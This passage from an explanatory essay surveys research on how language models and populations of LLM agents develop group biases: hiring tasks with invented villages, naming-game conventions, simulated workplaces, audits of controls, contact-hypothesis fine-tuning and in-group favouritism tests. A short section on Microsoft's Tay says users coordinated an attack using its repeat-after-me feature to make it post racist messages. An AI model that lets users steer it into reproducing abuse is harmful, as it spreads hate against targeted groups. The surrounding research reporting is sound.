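Wu and colleagues, including Bai and Griffiths, turned this game into a hiring task for language models. The model acts as a consultant in a town whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it receives a job opening and one candidate from each village, recommends a candidate, and then learns whether the choice earned a point. There are 20 jobs of four kinds, from lawyers and doctors to receptionists and janitors. In the main experiment, every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job.

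The models sorted the villages into different kinds of job more strongly than human participants did. Newer and larger models sorted more strongly, although newer models do better on bias tests like BBQ. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw firmer conclusions from past results. If a Tufa candidate has done well as a banker, a capable model is more likely to pick a Tufa candidate for the next job in finance.

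Because the villages are invented, ordinary stereotypes from text cannot explain the result. (The names come from Bai, Fiske and Griffiths's experiments, so a model may have processed text about those, but this would not tell it which village to prefer for which job.)

The models' beliefs did not track real differences between villages either. In another version, candidates from each village succeeded 90% of the time at one kind of job and 75% to 85% of the time at three others. When asked afterwards which village was best at a job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 did not help.

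Wu and colleagues then tried to reduce the sorting:

| Change | Effect on sorting by group |
|---|---|
| Success rate of 10% instead of 90% | Weaker, but below the threshold for random hiring only for GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude 4 Sonnet with it |
| Realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job (GPT-4o only) | Weaker than at 90%, but no longer close to random hiring |
| More information about each candidate | Weaker in most models, especially when the information was relevant |
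| Appeals to fairness or equality | Sometimes weaker |
| A bonus for variety | Weaker than in random hiring for almost all models, but Gemini stayed biased |

The researchers also tested the effect of adding information about refugees in a different task, in which models assigned them to Canadian cities. Adding age and education lowered the index of sorting by ethnic group by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The models may have started to associate success with age or education instead of ethnicity. That would reduce ethnic bias but could create a new bias against, for example, older refugees.

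The bonus worked best because it paid the model to explore. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that village for that kind of job)

Suppose ten openings of one kind come up. Ten hires from the same village earn a total bonus of 2.9 points, while hires spread as evenly as possible over the four villages earn 6.7. The 3.8-point difference is large compared with the nine points that the hires themselves earn on average. A general request to be fair does not change the score.

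This result shows whom the model hires but not how it rates the villages, since a model could receive the bonus and still rate one village above the others.

### Preferences that no single agent shows at first

The experiments so far each have one decision-maker. When many language models interact, the group can develop a preference that does not appear in tests of a single model.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with the naming game, which is simpler than the language games described earlier because it has no scene. Two agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they do not. The researchers repeatedly paired 24 copies of the same model at random and offered ten letters as names. Each agent's prompt contained its last five exchanges and did not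 mention that there were more than two players.

In three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Any letter would have worked equally well, but some won much more often than others. In two of the models, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, single agents with no history had shown no reliable preference among the ten letters. When the researchers offered only the letters Q and M, none of the four models had a reliable initial preference, but the populations still favoured one letter.

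The preference appears once agents have a history. After a match, an agent nearly always repeats the letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switches. The interesting case is an agent that has failed twice, once with each letter. These are the figures for Llama 3.1:

| First exchange | Second exchange | Chance of returning to the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |
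| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 45.1% |

The two histories are mirror images, so an agent with no preference would respond to both the same way. By the third exchange, agents choose M 56.3% of the time. Other agents then encounter M more often, have more success with it and repeat it, until all of them use it.

The group's preference therefore starts with the individual agents. Each one already responds unequally to the two letters, but only in situations that a test of its first choice doesn't cover. Interaction creates those situations and then amplifies the difference.

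This preference among letters is not prejudice, because the letters do not stand for people and nobody is worse off when the agents settle on M. The experiment matters for social bias because it shows that testing one agent can fail to predict what many agents will do together.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, reply that every model they questioned assumed it had a single partner. An agent following the usual advice for two players would keep the first letter that worked, which would make it harder for a large group to agree. Prior knowledge of the game also does not determine which letter should win. The objection is therefore stronger against the finding that populations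 agree than against the finding that they favour certain letters.

A later study used words for social groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had populations choose between two words, such as *man* and *woman*. To simulate large populations, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. In Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, 24 agents changed the initial preferences in three ways:

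| Words | Single agents at the start | Word the population favoured |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leaned towards *Mexican* | *Mexican*, more strongly |
| White, African | No preference | *African* |
| straight, gay | Leaned towards *straight* | *gay* |

The preferences were stronger in larger populations. In one series with GPT-4o, *African* won 63% of the games in the smallest population and all of them in the largest. Llama agents switched from *straight* to *gay* only in populations of six or more, so a test with two or three agents would not have shown the switch.

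Even with these words, the result is a preference for a label. If a population settles on *gay* as its password, that doesn't show that it would treat gay people better or worse. To test that, researchers would have to ask the agents to make a decision about people after the game.

### A simulated workplace and a warning about controls

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026; first posted in August 2025) uses a setting closer to decisions about people. Its agents have numbers instead of names and work in a simulated office. A program gives each agent a random job, such as data scientist or janitor, and every agent succeeds at every job 80% of the time. All the agents see the results and discuss them. In some runs, another agent then takes over as boss and assigns the jobs. At the end, the agents say which of them are suited to which jobs.

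Within a single run, the agents strongly linked certain colleagues, who were identified by number, with certain jobs. Averaged over all runs, the links were nearly even, so the models did not start with a preference for particular numbers. When descriptions of age, gender and appearance replaced the numbers, familiar stereotypes appeared across runs.

The agents tied people more strongly to one kind of role when an agent boss assigned jobs than when jobs were assigned at random. An index of this tendency averaged about 0.9 with a boss and 0.7 with random assignment. Through adaptive exploration, a boss can give someone who succeeded as a data scientist the same job again, and the new successes then seem to confirm the choice.

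But these agents judged individuals, not groups. It is reasonable to think that a colleague who has often succeeded as a data scientist is good at the job, even if others would have done as well. Guo and Xu compared random assignment with assignment by a boss, but they did not compare agents that talked with agents that didn't, so the experiment does not show what the conversations contributed. They also had a language model read the records, but it found stereotypes in 98% to 100% of the runs in every condition, so its judgments cannot be used to distinguish the conditions.

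Results like these need controls. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026), Chen warns that most reported collective effects in societies of language models vanish or reverse under proper controls. Chen's source is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in which Zhou, Huang and colleagues audited 576 simulations. They make the weaker claim that such effects "often" vanish or reverse, based on repeating five experiments.

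In one of the five experiments, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share who believed a piece of fake news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, the patterns of friends and enemies that agents formed matched the predictions of a well-known theory in 61% of cases, but in 34% when the agents had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom. In a third, agents followed a majority less often when they took part in a discussion instead of reading a count of votes. In a fourth, messages passed down a chain changed faster without an instruction to be accurate. In the fifth, on how friendship networks grow, the main pattern remained.

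Zhou and colleagues chose these five experiments partly because each broke one of their rules, so the results can't be generalized to most studies. None was about stereotypes or naming games. The audit also excludes research on how a population of models behaves, such as the naming game, when it isn't used to learn about people.

Some of the audit's concerns apply to research on stereotypes. Six of the 576 simulations were about stereotypes and social bias, and none met the standard for comparison with data from people. In 65% of cases, six recent models could also identify what an experiment was testing. A model that recognises a test of fairness may behave more fairly than usual, which some researchers suspect happened in the hiring audits. That would make simulations understate bias. Wu and colleagues' results are better supported than Guo and Xu's because Wu's team compared models with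 people and showed which changes to the task weakened the effect.

### Tay and its users

A system that interacts with people can also learn their prejudices. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations with young Americans on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that some users had coordinated an attack on a weakness in the system. Users could tell Tay to repeat their words, so some of its worst messages were copied rather than learned. Lee also wrote that about 40 million people in China were using a similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce. The two systems differed in more than their users, but the comparison suggests that learning from conversation does not always turn out as it did for Tay.

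The chatbot Tay learned from live conversations and feedback, and it produced the abuse that the people teaching it wanted. Today's chatbots do not usually change their weights during a conversation, which prevents this from happening in the same way. They can still adapt to a prejudiced user within one conversation, since people tend to reward agreement.

### Contact between groups of people

People learn language through the kind of interaction that Beuls and Van Eecke recommend, and they still hold stereotypes. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan modelled their tests on psychological tests whose participants had all learned to speak by talking with others. Children talk mostly with their families and neighbours, who may share the same beliefs about people they seldom meet.

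In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact with members of another group reduces prejudice if the groups have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authorities. This is called the contact hypothesis.

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was −0.21, which means that contact accounts for about 4% of the variation in prejudice. The correlation was stronger, at −0.29, in programmes designed to meet Allport's conditions, but it was also present without them. Many of the studies were surveys, in which less prejudiced people may have sought more contact.

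In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) applied a stricter standard. They found only 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured prejudice at least a day after the contact began. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, which would make a typical participant less prejudiced than about 65% of the people without contact. This is close to the earlier estimate, a correlation of −0.21, which corresponds to about 0.43 standard deviations.

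The stricter review therefore supports a modest effect, though the effect was weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice than for some other kinds. None of the studies tested racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25.

The kind of contact matters too. In *Types of Contact* (2021), Matt Lowe randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams and opponents. Playing on the same team led to more friendships across castes and less favouritism towards one's own. Playing against men from other castes generally had the opposite effect. Teammates and opponents all shared a field, a game and a clear result, so a shared setting with goals and feedback was not enough to reduce bias.

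### Contact in a prompt

Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tried to apply the contact hypothesis to language models in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*. They wrote 108,000 prompts describing different forms of social contact and used them to measure 13 kinds of bias in three models, Llama 2, Tulu and NousHermes. The models gave biased answers to many of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on such prompts paired with unbiased answers. One pass over the training examples reduced the measured bias in Llama 2 by up to 40%.

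This is evidence that fine-tuning aimed at social bias can work, which Yahia and colleagues' study of ordinary post-training did not test. It is not evidence about situated interaction, because the model only reads a description of contact. The model has no partner, no shared scene and no goal that depends on another person, and nothing happens if it misunderstands. The fine-tuning data already contains the correct answer, so the model does not have to discover anything about the group.

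The unbiased answers alone could explain the improvement. A fair test would be to train a second model on the same answers, paired with prompts that don't describe contact. If both models improved equally, the descriptions of contact would be unnecessary.

### What decides the direction

Contact may help partly because it makes people explore. In the experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed, the researchers decided who would have contact, so participants met people they might have avoided, much like the simulated decision-maker that picked groups at random. This would explain how interaction can create a stereotype when people choose their partners and weaken one when somebody else chooses. Exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because Lowe also assigned the cricket opponents at random.

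What agents observe during the interaction also matters. Chen tested this by giving language models invented records of ten rounds in which two groups with arbitrary names had shared out points. Each model then divided ten points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other. The table shows how many more points the member of its own group received:

| Model | Record: each group favours itself | Record: everyone shares equally | Record: own group favours the other |
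|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Most of the models copied whatever their group had done. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own. When GPT-6 Astra played real rounds with copies of itself, it split the points evenly almost every time, so there was no favouritism to copy. The same model can therefore treat both groups fairly or favour its own, depending on how the rest of its group behaves.

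Experience with individuals could outweigh the example set by the model's own group. In another set of records, each group favoured itself, but one member of the model's group had been stingy and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group. This resembles a benefit of contact between groups, but Chen tested only how the models treated that outsider, not whether they began to treat the rest of the outsider's group better.

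In these games, an agent at least learns from feedback what its partners did. In hiring, an employer learns how the chosen candidate performs, but not how the rejected ones would have performed. Employers therefore soon discover when they have trusted the wrong candidate, but not when their distrust of a rejected one was mistaken. An applicant who complains can supply some of the missing information, if the system treats the complaint as a reason to change.

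A few participants can have a large influence, especially if they are well connected. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated naming games among 10,000 agents that had already settled on a word. The researchers added stubborn agents that always used the other word and measured what share it took to change everyone's choice. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had far more connections than the rest, the typical share was 16% when the stubborn agents were in random positions, 3% when they had the most connections, and 35% when they had the fewest.

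In rare cases, the network connecting the agents changed which word they settled on. A population of 1,000 GPT-4o agents settled on *she* rather than *he* in 95% of games when any agent could meet any other, but on *he* in 71% when each agent had only four fixed partners. To prevent a skewed convention, a developer would have to test the network as well as the model.

Exploring means giving something up, so a learner will not do it without a reason. Wu and colleagues used a bonus to provide that reason, but they warn that enforcing variety can lower overall success if groups differ in their chances of succeeding, for instance because of education. In the language games that Beuls and Van Eecke describe, agents need no such bonus, because the program decides who talks to whom and about what. An agent that chose its own partners could keep returning to the ones it already understood.
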